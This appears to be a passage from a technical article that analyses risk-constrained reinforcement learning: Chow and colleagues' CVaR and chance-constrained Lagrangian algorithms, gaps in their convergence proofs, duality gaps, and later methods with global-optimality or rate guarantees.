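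ν ← Γ_ν [ ν − η_ν ( λ + (V̂(x⁰, ν + Δ) − V̂(x⁰, ν − Δ)) / 2Δ ) ].

V̂ is the critic's estimate, so this calculation needs no extra episodes and can run at every step. For the policy that always gambles, with λ = 0.1, ν = 5 and Δ = 1, an accurate critic gives 1.2 at a budget of ν + Δ = 6 and 1.8 at a budget of ν − Δ = 4. The slope is (1.2 − 1.8)/2 = −0.3, so the gradient is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 and ν rises towards the VaR of 10.

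Dividing by 2Δ magnifies the critic's errors when Δ is small, so the convergence theorem requires those errors to shrink faster than Δ. Every episode also starts with a budget of exactly ν, so the critic has to estimate the values on either side of ν from its features and from earlier episodes that used a different ν.

The semi-trajectory algorithm waits for the end of the episode and checks whether the budget ran out:

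ν ← Γ_ν [ ν − η_ν · λ ( 1 − 1{s_T ≤ 0} / (1 − α) ) ].

This is the trajectory-based update with a batch of one. For the always-gambling policy at ν = 5, three out of four episodes use up the budget, so the average gradient is again −0.2. The estimate doesn't depend on the critic's accuracy, but it is noisier and is available only once per episode.

SPSA and the semi-trajectory estimate can disagree when the policy uses s. Suppose a policy gambles only when its budget is at least 10. Lowering ν from 10 to 9 changes the penalty and also stops the policy from gambling. SPSA includes this change in behaviour, while the semi-trajectory estimate holds behaviour fixed. The difference disappears if the policy is optimal at every budget, because small changes to an optimal choice have no first-order effect on its value.

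### How the λ estimate changed between 2014 and 2017

The factor 1/(1 − γ) in the λ estimate is correct only for a particular way of sampling. The agent must draw states from the discounted occupation measure, in which step k has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ. It could do this by stopping each run with probability 1 − γ at every step and using only the step at which it stopped, but that would waste most of the data. An agent that simply runs its policy should instead weight the final excess by γᵀ. The two versions of the paper make different choices in their pseudocode:

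| Version | SPSA algorithm | Semi-trajectory algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Every step, excess weighted by γᵏ/(1 − α) | Once per episode, excess weighted by γᵀ/(1 − α) |
| 2017 | Every step, excess weighted by 1/((1 − α)(1 − γ)) | Every step, same weight |

According to the text of the 2017 version, the semi-trajectory algorithm updates λ only at the end of an episode, which contradicts the paper's pseudocode.

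These details affect which constraint the algorithm enforces. In an episode that ends after 20 steps, with γ = 0.95, a per-step rule adds ν − β to the λ update 21 times, counting the terminal state, but adds the excess only once. For an agent that just runs its policy, the 2014 SPSA rule therefore gives the excess 1/21 of its proper weight relative to ν − β, and λ can settle while the CVaR is above the limit. The 2017 rule gives the excess about 2.7 times its proper weight, which makes the constraint too strict. The 2014 semi-trajectory rule adds each term once per episode, so it avoids both problems and is the safest of the four for ordinary episodes.

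In 2014, Chow and Ghavamzadeh also proposed an alternative with two critics. One predicts the ordinary cost, and the other predicts the excess over ν without the factor λ. The second critic's prediction at the start of an episode supplies the missing part of the λ-gradient, so the algorithm can adjust λ before the episode ends. The critics also don't have to be retrained whenever λ changes. Chow and colleagues dropped this design in the 2017 version because a second approximation adds error and slows convergence.

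### The same construction for a chance constraint

In Chow and colleagues' undiscounted chance-constrained version, the starting budget is the cost limit β, and each cost simply reduces s by its own amount. The terminal cost becomes λ · 1{s_T ≤ 0}, and the value at the start is

V(x⁰, β) = −E[R] + λ P(Z ≥ β).

The algorithm updates the critic, the policy and λ once per episode. It sums the temporal-difference updates for v and θ over the episode's steps, and updates λ as the trajectory-based algorithm does, with a batch of one episode.

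Tracking the budget worsens a weakness of chance constraints. If costs are never negative, an agent whose budget has reached zero will incur the penalty whatever it does next, so it has no reason to avoid further cost and can pursue reward alone. Under a CVaR constraint, the agent still has a reason to limit further cost.

### Which later methods keep the augmented state

Researchers also track past cost or reward for other purposes. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists several examples, including constraints that must hold at every step, not only in total. Tangri and Calliess add accumulated cost to the state to write the second moment of the cost as a sum over steps.

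Among deep learning methods with a CVaR constraint, CVaR-CPO and VIA include the budget in the policy's input. VIA is the robot navigation method from *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. In that paper, both methods' policies receive 26 numbers, 25 describing the robot's situation and one giving the budget. Ying and colleagues' CPPO, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC) and Trust Region CVaR (TRC) leave the budget out. The policy in Chow and colleagues' own trajectory-based algorithm also takes only x as input, although an implementer could add s.

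VIA's budget differs from the one derived above because its starting value tracks the VaR of the undiscounted episode cost, but the update divides by γ = 0.99 at every step. After 100 steps without cost, a budget of 10 has grown to about 27, although the undiscounted allowance is still 10. The policy therefore receives an inflated budget late in an episode.

Dropping the budget simplifies the method and removes an input that shifts whenever ν changes, but the policy can no longer take less risk after a high-cost start or more risk after a low-cost one. The method can still enforce the CVaR limit, but it may have to give up reward to do so, as the blind policy does in the two-step example. A critic without the budget also can't predict whether the next unit of cost will fall in the tail.

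The loss is zero if x already reveals the accumulated cost, for instance through a damage reading, or if the only possible cost is a collision that ends the episode. It can be large when costs build up gradually and the agent can still choose how much more risk to take.

The navigation results don't isolate the effect of the budget. VIA collided in 1.7% of runs and CVaR-CPO in 24%, while WCSAC, which has no budget input, collided in 12%. VIA and CVaR-CPO differ in other ways, including how they update ν and λ, so a fair test would be to train the same algorithm with and without s.

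## What the convergence theorems prove and assume

Chow and colleagues state six convergence theorems, three for each kind of constraint. The theorems describe the limit of infinitely many updates and hold almost surely (with probability 1).

| Theorem | Algorithm | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Trajectory-based, CVaR | The policy converges to a local optimum |
| 10 | Critic alone, CVaR | The critic's weights converge while the policy stays fixed |
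| 12 | Actor-critic, CVaR | The policy converges to a local optimum if the critic's error vanishes |
| 13 | Trajectory-based, chance constraint | As in Theorem 7 |
| 14 | Critic alone, chance constraint | As in Theorem 10 |
| 15 | Actor-critic, chance constraint | As in Theorem 12 |

A local optimum is a policy that satisfies the constraint and has at least as high an expected return as any similar policy that satisfies it. The appendices prove Theorems 7, 10 and 12 in full, but only sketch proofs of Theorems 13 to 15 that refer to those proofs. Most of the argument is therefore in the proof of Theorem 7, which is sound for ν but has gaps for θ and λ. The algorithm can get stuck or cycle forever on some very small tasks that meet every listed assumption.

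### Turning updates into differential equations

The proofs treat the updates as a noisy, step-by-step solution of a differential equation. A two-variable example shows the idea. Suppose the problem is to minimise ½(θ − 3)² subject to θ ≤ 1. The Lagrangian is ½(θ − 3)² + λ(θ − 1), and the updates are

θ ← θ + η_θ (3 − λ − θ + noise)

λ ← λ + η_λ (θ − 1 + noise).

If the noise averages zero and the steps keep shrinking, the errors cancel over many updates. The path of θ then follows a smooth curve, with each step size counting as a small amount of elapsed time. λ barely moves while θ settles, because η_λ is much smaller than η_θ. One can therefore hold λ constant and solve

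dθ/dt = 3 − λ − θ.

From any starting point, θ approaches θ*(λ) = 3 − λ. On λ's slower clock, θ has always just settled, so one can put θ*(λ) in its place:

dλ/dt = (3 − λ) − 1 = 2 − λ.

λ therefore approaches 2 and θ approaches 1, which is the correct answer.

Chow and colleagues make this rigorous with a theorem from Vivek Borkar's 2008 textbook on stochastic approximation. The update directions must be Lipschitz, meaning that they change at a bounded rate as the variables change. The noise must have zero mean and bounded variance. The fast variable must have a stable resting point that is a Lipschitz function of the slow variable, as 3 − λ is in the example. There, each λ has one resting point, which attracts the fast variable from every starting point. If a resting point attracts only from nearby starting points, the theorem covers only runs that stay near it.

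The example would converge even if the ratio η_λ/η_θ stayed fixed, though above a ratio of 1/4, θ and λ overshoot the solution and spiral in towards it. The proof depends on separating the two speeds, but an algorithm may converge without that separation.

### How slowly the speeds separate

The theorems require three things of the step sizes. The steps of each variable must have an infinite sum, so that the variable can travel any distance. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the accumulated noise stays bounded. Finally, the ratios η_θ/η_ν and η_λ/η_θ must shrink to zero. At iteration k, a valid choice is

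η_ν = k^−0.6, η_θ = k^−0.8, η_λ = k^−1.

| Iteration | η_λ/η_θ | η_λ/η_ν |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 1 million | 0.063 | 0.0040 |
| 1 billion | 0.016 | 0.00025 |

After a million iterations, λ's steps are still about 6% as large as θ's, and the ratio falls to 1% only after ten billion. Other exponents help little because they must be above 0.5 and at most 1. With three evenly spaced speeds, the ratio after a million iterations is at best about 3%. With the four speeds of the actor-critic algorithms, it is at best about 10%.

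The slowest variable, λ, may also change too little in a practical number of iterations. The first million values of 1/k sum to only 14.4. If the λ-gradient stayed at 4.5, as in the batch of ten episodes, λ would rise by about 65 in a million iterations and would need about 2.5 billion to rise by 100. Multiplying η_λ by a constant speeds this up and still satisfies the conditions, but the theorems don't show how to choose the constant.

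### The proof for ν

ν is the fastest variable, so the proof holds θ and λ constant. The ν-gradient depends on the share of episodes that cost at least ν, which jumps whenever ν passes a possible cost. Chow and colleagues therefore use a differential inclusion, a differential equation that allows a range of speeds at each jump. They then show that L falls along every path until ν stops. In the interior of ν's permitted range, it falls at a rate equal to the square of the gradient. A quantity with this property is called a Lyapunov function.

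L is convex in ν, so ν can converge only to a minimizer, which is either the VaR or a point in the adjacent interval where L is flat. The argument holds for both continuous and discrete costs.

However, the size of ν's updates is proportional to λ. If λ is 0.001 after a million iterations, ν's effective step is about 60 times smaller than θ's, although ν is the faster variable in the proof. This usually does little harm, because a small λ also makes the penalty small.

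The actor-critic proof has a more serious problem. Chow and colleagues reuse the same argument, but here changing ν also changes the starting budget and therefore the agent's behaviour. L may no longer be convex in ν, so ν may stop at a local minimum.

### The proof for θ

For the policy, the proof holds λ constant and replaces ν with the value it converges to, ν*(θ). The policy parameter θ then moves down the gradient of L, and L again serves as the Lyapunov function. θ can stop only where the gradient is zero, or at the edge of the permitted set Θ if the gradient step points outwards.

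This argument assumes that ν*(θ) is Lipschitz. But a finite task has finitely many possible episode costs, and its VaR jumps from one to another as the policy changes. Suppose an agent in a one-step task takes a risky action with probability p. The action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 10, and the alternative gives no reward and no cost. At α = 0.9, the VaR is 0 for p up to 0.1 and 10 for larger p. The CVaR is 100p for p up to 0.1 and 10 for larger p.

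A differential inclusion could probably handle the jump, as it does for ν. The flat stretch of the CVaR is harder. Suppose the limit is 8 and p ranges from 0.05 to 0.95. The best permitted policy is p = 0.08. A run that starts at p = 0.5 with ν = 10 gets no penalty gradient, because the CVaR is already at its maximum and a small change in p doesn't affect it. The reward pushes p up to 0.95, and λ rises to its cap.

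Doubling the cap on λ doesn't help, because p = 0.95 with ν = 10 is a local minimum of L for every λ. Chow and colleagues argue that λ can grow without bound only if no policy satisfies the constraint, but here p = 0.05 satisfies it, with a CVaR of 5. Noise may move the policy away from this minimum, since the penalty reappears whenever ν drops below 10, but these drops get smaller as ν's step size shrinks. The same problem can occur with any all-or-nothing failure that the current policy causes in more than a fraction 1 − α of episodes.

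The proof also has to show that θ converges to a local minimum of L and not to another point with zero gradient. Chow and colleagues argue by contradiction. If the limit θ* were not a local minimum, some nearby policy would have a lower L. Starting from that policy, L could only decrease, yet θ would converge to θ*, where L is higher.

The proof is flawed because the motion from the nearby policy need not end at θ*. For example, L = θ³ has zero gradient at θ = 0 but no minimum there. L is lower at θ = −0.1, and from there the motion leads away from 0, so no contradiction arises. Noise usually carries an algorithm past such points, but the proof doesn't use this.

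### The proof for λ

The last stage treats θ and ν as having converged for each value of λ. Let L*(λ) be the value of L at the point they converge to. By the envelope theorem, the slope of L* equals the derivative of L with respect to λ with θ and ν held fixed, which is H − β. The λ update therefore performs gradient ascent on L*.

Chow and colleagues then examine where λ can stop. If λ stops below its cap, H can't exceed β, or λ would still be rising. If H is below β, λ must be zero, or λ would still be falling. This part of the proof is sound and usefully shows that if all three variables converge and λ ends below its cap, the final policy satisfies the CVaR constraint.

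It is harder to show that the variables converge at all. The proof takes the settled policy θ*(λ) to be a Lipschitz function of λ, and this fails in the two-step gambling task from the previous section. With a CVaR limit of 12, the best policy always gambles after a first cost of 0 and gambles with probability q = 0.2 after a first cost of 10. If the policy already always gambles after a first cost of 0, and ν is at the VaR of 10, the Lagrangian is

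L = −0.5 − 0.5q + λ(10q − 2).

L is lowest at q = 1 when λ is below 0.05 and at q = 0 when λ is above 0.05, so the settled policy jumps from always gambling to never gambling as λ rises past 0.05. At exactly 0.05, L is the same for every q, so minimizing L does not move q towards 0.2. If the ratio of speeds stays fixed, q and λ circle the solution under the differential equations without approaching it.

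The envelope argument has a related weakness. It shows that L* is continuous using a bound that holds if θ*(λ) is the global minimum for each λ, but the algorithm finds local minima. When a local minimum disappears and the policy moves to another, L* can drop suddenly.

### When no saddle point exists

The final step of the proof concludes that the limit is a local saddle point and therefore a local optimum. A saddle point is a local optimum, but the converse doesn't always hold. Chow and colleagues assume that some policy satisfies the constraint strictly, which they say is needed to guarantee a local saddle point, but this assumption isn't sufficient.

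Suppose an agent makes two choices and picks "fast" with the same probability θ each time. It earns 1 if both choices are fast, so its expected return is θ². A fast first choice leads to an accident with a cost of 1 in 10% of cases, and there are no other costs. At α = 0.9, the CVaR is exactly θ. Let the limit be 0.5 and let θ range from 0.1 to 0.9. With ν at the VaR, which is 0, the Lagrangian is

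L = −θ² + λ(θ − 0.5).

The best permitted policy is θ = 0.5, but L has no saddle point for the algorithm to find. L is strictly concave in θ for every λ, so its minima over θ are always at the ends of the range, 0.1 and 0.9. The constraint fails at θ = 0.9. It holds strictly at θ = 0.1, so a saddle point there would need λ = 0, but with λ = 0, L falls as θ rises from 0.1.

What happens instead is a cycle:

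1. With θ at 0.9, the constraint fails and λ rises.
2. When λ passes 1.8, the slope of L at θ = 0.9 changes sign and θ falls all the way to 0.1.
3. The constraint is now slack, so λ falls.
4. When λ drops below 0.2, θ climbs back to 0.9.

The policy alternates between CVaRs of 0.9 and 0.1, and is never both safe and close to the best return for long. Limiting the probability of an accident to 5% gives the same Lagrangian with λ rescaled, so the example also contradicts Theorem 13.

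The problem arises because both choices share one parameter, which makes the return convex in θ. Neural networks also share parameters across all states. A large enough quadratic penalty on the constraint violation would create a minimum at θ = 0.5, but the 2017 algorithms don't include such a penalty.

### Testing the assumptions

**Finite tasks.** The theorems assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps under every policy. A time limit satisfies the second assumption if the state includes the elapsed time. The theorems don't cover a robot with continuous sensor readings, because it has infinitely many possible states.

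**Smooth policies.** The action probabilities must be differentiable in θ, with Lipschitz gradients. A softmax policy, which converts scores into probabilities, meets this condition if the scores are smooth. The proofs also divide by the probabilities, so these must stay above some positive number. A softmax policy meets this second condition if Θ is bounded. Chow and colleagues justify it by saying that the probabilities take only finitely many values, which isn't true while θ varies.

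The convergence theorems assume that a **strictly feasible policy** exists, meaning one with H strictly below β. Users often can't check this before training, and the one-step task shows that the algorithm may not reach such a policy even if it exists.

The algorithm projects θ, ν and λ onto bounded sets, so Theorem 7 guarantees a local optimum only within Θ, the set allowed for θ. A softmax policy becomes deterministic only as its scores go to infinity. If the best policy is deterministic, the algorithm will therefore stop at the edge of Θ, and a larger Θ would give a slightly better policy.

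Theorems 12 and 15 require the critic's error to shrink to zero. This error is the Bellman residual, the largest mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation. The critic is a weighted sum of fixed features, so in practice those features must be able to represent the value function of the policies that training approaches. A separate feature for every augmented state would be enough, but this is feasible only in small tasks.

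A small residual can still allow a large error in the predicted value. The error is at most the residual divided by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99 a residual of 0.1 allows an error of 10. The bound on the resulting error in the policy gradient contains the factor (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², which is 19,900 for the same γ. These are worst cases, and typical errors may be far smaller. If the residual doesn't vanish, Chow and colleagues prove only that θ converges to a point where the critic's approximate gradient is zero, and that point may not be a local optimum.

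Theorem 10 also states the wrong limit for the critic. It states that the critic converges to the weights that minimise the squared Bellman residual, but the proof leads to the fixed point of the temporal-difference update. Suppose state A has a cost of 1 and leads to state B, which has no cost and ends the episode. Let γ be 0.5, and let the critic predict v for A and 2v for B. The squared residual is smallest at v = 0, but the temporal-difference update converges to v = 0.5. The two solutions agree if the features can represent the true values, so the mistake doesn't affect Theorem 12.

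For the version that estimates the ν-gradient by perturbing the starting budget by Δ, the proof requires the squares of η_ν/Δ to have a finite sum. The stated condition is weaker because it requires this only for η_θ/Δ, which is smaller. Δ should therefore satisfy the stronger condition.

Theorems 10 and 12 require samples from the discounted occupation measure, which an agent doesn't get by just following its policy. Chow and colleagues leave convergence under ordinary sampling to future work. They knew of no rigorous analysis of that case and describe the problem as common to all discounted actor-critic algorithms of this type. The trajectory-based algorithm avoids the problem because it uses complete episodes, and the chance-constrained actor-critic algorithm avoids it because it doesn't discount and sums its updates over each episode.

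### Prashanth's sketch and a later survey

Prashanth's shorter 2014 outline follows the same overall plan, in which the VaR and CVaR estimates converge first, then the policy, then λ. For the last stage, Prashanth refers to earlier work on constrained problems and to the envelope theorem. The outline therefore doesn't settle whether θ*(λ) is Lipschitz or whether a saddle point exists.

Prashanth's proof outline also has gaps of its own. The general result it uses for the VaR estimate requires a Lipschitz update direction, but the direction can jump because the tasks have finitely many states and actions. The policy update has no projection to keep θ bounded. The general result would cover this if the Lyapunov function grew without limit as θ grew, but the Lyapunov function here is the Lagrangian, which doesn't grow that way for a softmax policy with bounded costs and episode lengths. The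 outline also analyses an update that uses the correct gradient, but the printed pseudocode doesn't compute that gradient.

Prashanth and Fu make a more modest claim in their survey, that for a general risk constraint and a fixed λ, θ converges to the set of points where the projected gradient of the Lagrangian is zero. This avoids the faulty inference that a point with zero gradient must be a local minimum. They also state that λ converges and that the final policy satisfies the constraint, but they omit the technical details of the envelope argument and refer readers to earlier papers.

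Their theorems also assume that the risk estimate is unbiased. Only the gradient estimates may be biased, and that bias must fade as training goes on. A CVaR estimate from a finite batch is generally biased, so it doesn't strictly meet this condition. Separately, Prashanth and Fu say that the batches have to grow so that the bias vanishes in the limit. If the algorithm estimates gradients by perturbing θ by an amount δ, the batch size has to grow faster than 1/δ².

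### Finite training runs and neural networks

The theorems don't guarantee a globally optimal policy, even when their assumptions hold. Prashanth and Fu note that the related problem of finding the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance is NP-hard, even when the environment's transition probabilities are known. Theorems 7 to 15 also give no rate of convergence, so a user can't use them to work out how close a policy is to its limit after a given number of updates. Prashanth lists finite-time bounds as future work. Later researchers obtained convergence rates and global optimality results for related algorithms under other assumptions.

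Training itself isn't safe either. The multiplier λ rises when the constraint is violated, so the method typically learns by running policies that break the limit. The theorems don't bound how many such episodes occur or how severe they are. This matters little in a simulator, but a robot learning around people would need some other protection.

Deep learning violates several of these conditions. The proof of Theorem 10 reduces the critic to a system of linear equations, but a neural-network critic doesn't reduce to one. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, aren't differentiable everywhere. The projection also requires the weights to stay in a bounded set, which practitioners rarely enforce.

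Adam, an optimiser for neural networks, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. This changes the relative speeds of ν, θ and λ, so their learning rates no longer determine which is fastest. Adam also biases ν. With α = 0.99 and one episode per update, the ν-gradient at the VaR is λ in 99% of episodes and −99λ in the rest. These gradients average to zero if the cost is continuous, but Adam's divisor includes the latest gradient, so it shrinks the rare large gradients more than the common small ones. ν therefore tends to settle below the VaR. H is still an upper bound on the CVaR at this lower ν, so the error makes the constraint stricter.

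With constant learning rates, the squared steps sum to infinity and the noise never goes away. If η_ν is 0.1 and λ is 1, ν falls by 0.1 after each ordinary episode and jumps by 9.9 after each tail episode, however long training lasts. Larger batches and smaller rates reduce these fluctuations. Constant rates also fix the ratio between the speeds, but this is a smaller departure from the theorems' assumptions than it seems. The schedule in the table only lowers η_λ/η_θ to 0.06 after a million updates, and a user can set that ratio from the start.

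## Later proofs on duality, global optimality and rates

The 2017 theorems guarantee at most a local optimum, and the two-choice task in the previous section shows that the algorithm may never converge. Later researchers studied when a Lagrangian method can find the best policy that satisfies the constraints, and how quickly. The answers depend largely on the duality gap, which is zero for a mean-cost constraint under mild conditions but can be large for a CVaR constraint.

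### The duality gap

For a given multiplier λ, let d(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over the available policies:

d(λ) = max over π of { E[R] − λ (E[Z] − β) }.

If a policy meets the constraint, the inner bracket is zero or negative, so its Lagrangian is at least its return. Therefore d(λ) is never below the best permitted return, P\*. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes d(λ). If the minimum is D\*, the duality gap is D\* − P\*. When there is a gap, no λ makes the best permitted policy also maximize the Lagrangian.

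In the two-choice task, the agent picks "fast" with the same probability θ both times, its return is θ², and the constraint is θ ≤ 0.5, so P\* is 0.25. The Lagrangian θ² − λ(θ − 0.5) is highest at one end of the permitted range, so d(λ) is the larger of 0.01 + 0.4λ (at θ = 0.1) and 0.81 − 0.4λ (at θ = 0.9). The minimum of d(λ) is 0.41, at λ = 1, which leaves a duality gap of 0.16. The algorithm cycles because no λ makes θ = 0.5 the best choice.

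The duality gap arises because both choices share a parameter. If the agent could pick "fast" with probability 0.5 the first time and 0.9 the second, it would earn 0.45 with the same accident risk. At λ = 0.9, d(λ) is also 0.45, so the gap disappears.

### Why a mean-cost constraint has no gap

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero for problems with limits on discounted expected cost, provided that the agent can use any policy, rewards and costs are bounded, and some policy satisfies the constraints strictly. States and actions may be continuous.

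The proof uses the discounted occupation measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Expected return and expected cost are linear in this measure. For any two policies, there is a third whose occupation measure is the average of theirs, so its return and cost are also the averages of theirs. If a cost limit of 4 allows a return of 10 and a limit of 8 allows a return of 16, then a limit of 6 must allow a return of at least 13.

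The best return, plotted against the limit, is therefore a concave curve. At any limit that some policy satisfies strictly, there is a straight line that touches the curve there and lies on or above it everywhere else. The slope of this line is the λ for which d(λ) = P\*.

Neural networks can't represent every policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that this has little effect if they can approximate every policy closely. If for every policy there is a network whose action probabilities in each state differ from the policy's by at most ε in total, their occupation measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 for ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99. The single shared probability in the two-choice task is far too restrictive to meet this condition.

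*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained problems are no harder than ordinary ones, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the right multipliers. This is too optimistic in practice, because computing d(λ) requires finding the globally best policy for that λ, and even the right λ may not identify the right policy. In the gambling task from the previous section, the duality gap is zero once ν is fixed at 10, but at the correct λ some policies that violate the constraint still score as well as the best permitted one.

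### Why a CVaR constraint can have a gap

The averaging argument fails for CVaR because a mixture of two policies that meet the limit can exceed it. Let α = 0.8 and let the limit be 10. Policy A always has a cost of 10, so its CVaR is 10. Policy B has a cost of 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Half of its worst 20% of episodes have a cost of 20 and the other half have a cost of 0, so its CVaR is also 10. If the agent flips a fair coin before each episode to choose between them, 5% of episodes have a cost of 20 and 50% have a cost of 10. The worst 20% then consists of that 5% and another 15% with a cost of 10, so the mixture's CVaR is (0.05 × 20 + 0.15 × 10)/0.2 = 12.5, which is above the limit.

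The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula explains the increase. For any fixed ν, the expression H is an expectation, so its value for the mixture is the average of its values for A and B. But A has its minimum at ν = 10 and B at ν = 0, and the mixture has to use one ν for both:

| ν | H for A | H for B | H for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |

CVaR is concave in the cost distribution because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in that distribution. The convexity that makes it attractive in finance applies when an investor splits money between two portfolios, which averages their losses in each outcome, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. An agent that chooses between two policies at random gets no such offset, because each episode has the full cost of one or the other.

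The one-step task from the previous section, with its CVaR limit of 8, has a large duality gap. The risky action earns 1 and costs 10, and the best permitted policy takes it with probability p = 0.08, so P\* = 0.08. The dual value is 0.8, reached at λ = 0.1, where the Lagrangian is 0.8 at p = 0 and p = 1 and lower in between. The agent may use any p from 0 to 1, and p = 0 satisfies the constraint strictly, so the gap comes from the CVaR itself.

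A chance constraint with a fixed threshold avoids this problem, because the probability of exceeding the threshold is linear in the distribution. If the policy can be any function of the augmented state, which includes the remaining budget, the argument for mean-cost constraints also applies here and the duality gap is zero.

Duality gaps also appear when a constraint must hold for the worst of several possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval. The gap vanishes only when the interval shrinks to a single value.

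### Solving for the policy inside and ν outside

Since H is linear in the distribution once ν is fixed, one can split the problem in two. On the augmented state, the inner problem is an ordinary mean-cost problem with no duality gap. The outer problem is to find the ν whose inner solution has the highest return. In the one-step task, H = ν + 10(10 − ν)p for ν between 0 and 10, and the inner solutions are:

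| ν | Largest p with H ≤ 8 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 8 | None | None |

The outer search picks ν = 0 and recovers the true optimum.

This reverses part of the 2017 order, in which ν is the fastest variable and λ the slowest. Here the policy converges first, then λ, then ν. Suppose ν starts at 9. No policy meets the constraint, so λ rises, and once it passes 0.1 the best policy is never to take the risk. H then equals ν, so the update lowers ν until the constraint can hold. In this task, the 2017 algorithm could get stuck at ν = 10, and a nested algorithm can too if it starts at exactly that value. In larger tasks, the return may also have several local peaks as a function of ν.

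### A rate for constraints on individual steps

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) turns this nesting into an algorithm. An existing reinforcement learning program finds a policy for the current ν and λ, and gradient steps then adjust ν and λ. The theory covers CVaR and other risk measures with formulas of the same kind.

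Their CVaR applies to the costs of individual steps, not to the episode cost. It is the average over the worst share of steps, with later steps discounted. Suppose one policy incurs a cost of 1 on a random 10% of steps in every episode, while another incurs a cost of 1 on every step in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Both have the same per-step CVaR, so any limit on it allows both or neither. But if episodes last 100 steps, the first policy has episode costs of around 10, while the second has a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes.

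In return, the method does not need to include a budget in the state. With ν fixed, each step's penalty depends only on that step's cost, so any standard algorithm can optimise it. Lee and colleagues also argue that a per-step measure is more sensitive to rare, severe events late in an episode, which discounting would otherwise hide.

Lee and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for each fixed ν at which some policy satisfies the constraint strictly. The procedure is exact if the best ν lies in an interval of such values. This interval isn't known in advance, so they recommend a sensible starting guess. With near-universal neural networks, the remaining error is of order ε/(1 − γ), as it is for mean costs.

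They write that it is an open problem whether full duality holds without such conditions. If "full" means that the order of optimisation doesn't matter at all, it doesn't hold. For example, if the agent faces the risky choice from the one-step task at every step, the per-step CVaR again equals 100p up to p = 0.1 and 10 beyond it. Choosing λ before ν and the policy then gives a dual value ten times the best permitted return, even though the interval condition holds.

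The convergence theorem gives a rate, which the 2017 theorems lack. With noisy gradients, the number of iterations needed for accuracy ε grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving ε can take 256 times as many iterations. Here ε measures how close the algorithm is to a stationary point of the outer problem, where small changes in ν no longer help, not the distance from the best return or the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit. The count also excludes the work of the inner solver, which must return a nearly optimal policy at every iteration, so that the errors it causes in the gradients for ν and λ are at most about ε². Training a neural network by policy gradients isn't guaranteed to meet this requirement.

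For their experiments, Lee and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular policy gradient method, as the inner solver. They tested it on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety costs, and added noise to the robots' actions. In the navigation tasks, they compared the average of the last ten evaluation episodes with that of unconstrained PPO:

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, constrained | Reward, PPO | Reward, constrained |
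|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The method removed all violations in these episodes, but it lost almost 90% of the reward in the button task. Ten episodes without a violation are weak evidence about tail risk, since a policy that commits violations in a quarter of its episodes would get through ten without one about 6% of the time.

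These results also provide little evidence about CVaR in particular. The constrained quantity in the navigation tasks is either 0 or 1 at each step. If it is 1 on a fraction q of steps and the tail is the worst 10%, the per-step CVaR is 10q, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting CVaR to any value below 1 is therefore equivalent to limiting the mean to a tenth of that value, so a standard method with that mean limit would be solving the same problem.

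The velocity tasks are a better test because speed is continuous. There, ν settled at the intended upper quantile of the trained robots' speeds, measured over 100 episodes, as the theory predicts. This took between 5 and 18 million training steps and required careful tuning of the step sizes for ν and λ.

### A global optimum for tabular policies

*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) proves convergence to a global optimum under constraints on spectral risk measures of the episode cost. These measures are weighted averages of the cost quantiles, with more weight on the worse ones. CVaR is the case that gives equal weight to every quantile above α and none to the rest.

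For each candidate ν, the inner algorithm improves a separate policy on the augmented state. The update mainly raises the return when the policy meets the constraint H ≤ β, and mainly reduces the excess cost otherwise. This switching rule replaces a multiplier that would have to converge, so the proof doesn't rely on duality.

The outer algorithm gives each candidate ν a probability proportional to its weight. It scores a candidate by its policy's return minus a large penalty for any violation, and repeatedly adds this score to the logarithm of the candidate's weight. In the one-step task, ν = 0 scores 0.08 and ν = 2 scores 0.075 once their policies have converged. After 1,000 updates with a step size of 1, the logarithms differ by 5, so ν = 0 is about 150 times as likely as ν = 2. Because the algorithm compares all the candidates instead of following a gradient, it can't get stuck at a local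 maximum.

The theorems require a finite set of candidates, a finite augmented state space, and a policy with its own parameter for every augmented state and action. The finite state space is a demanding requirement. If each of 20 steps has a cost of 0 or 1, there are 21 possible total costs without discounting, but there can be more than a million with discounting. The theorems also give no convergence rate.

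The proof has two gaps. It requires each inner problem to have a strictly feasible policy, but H is never below ν when costs are non-negative, so no policy is feasible for a candidate ν above the limit. A large enough penalty should eliminate these candidates, though the proof doesn't show it. The final inequality is also slightly weaker than the theorem. It implies that the algorithm keeps producing permitted policies whose returns come arbitrarily close to the best, but not that every late policy is close.

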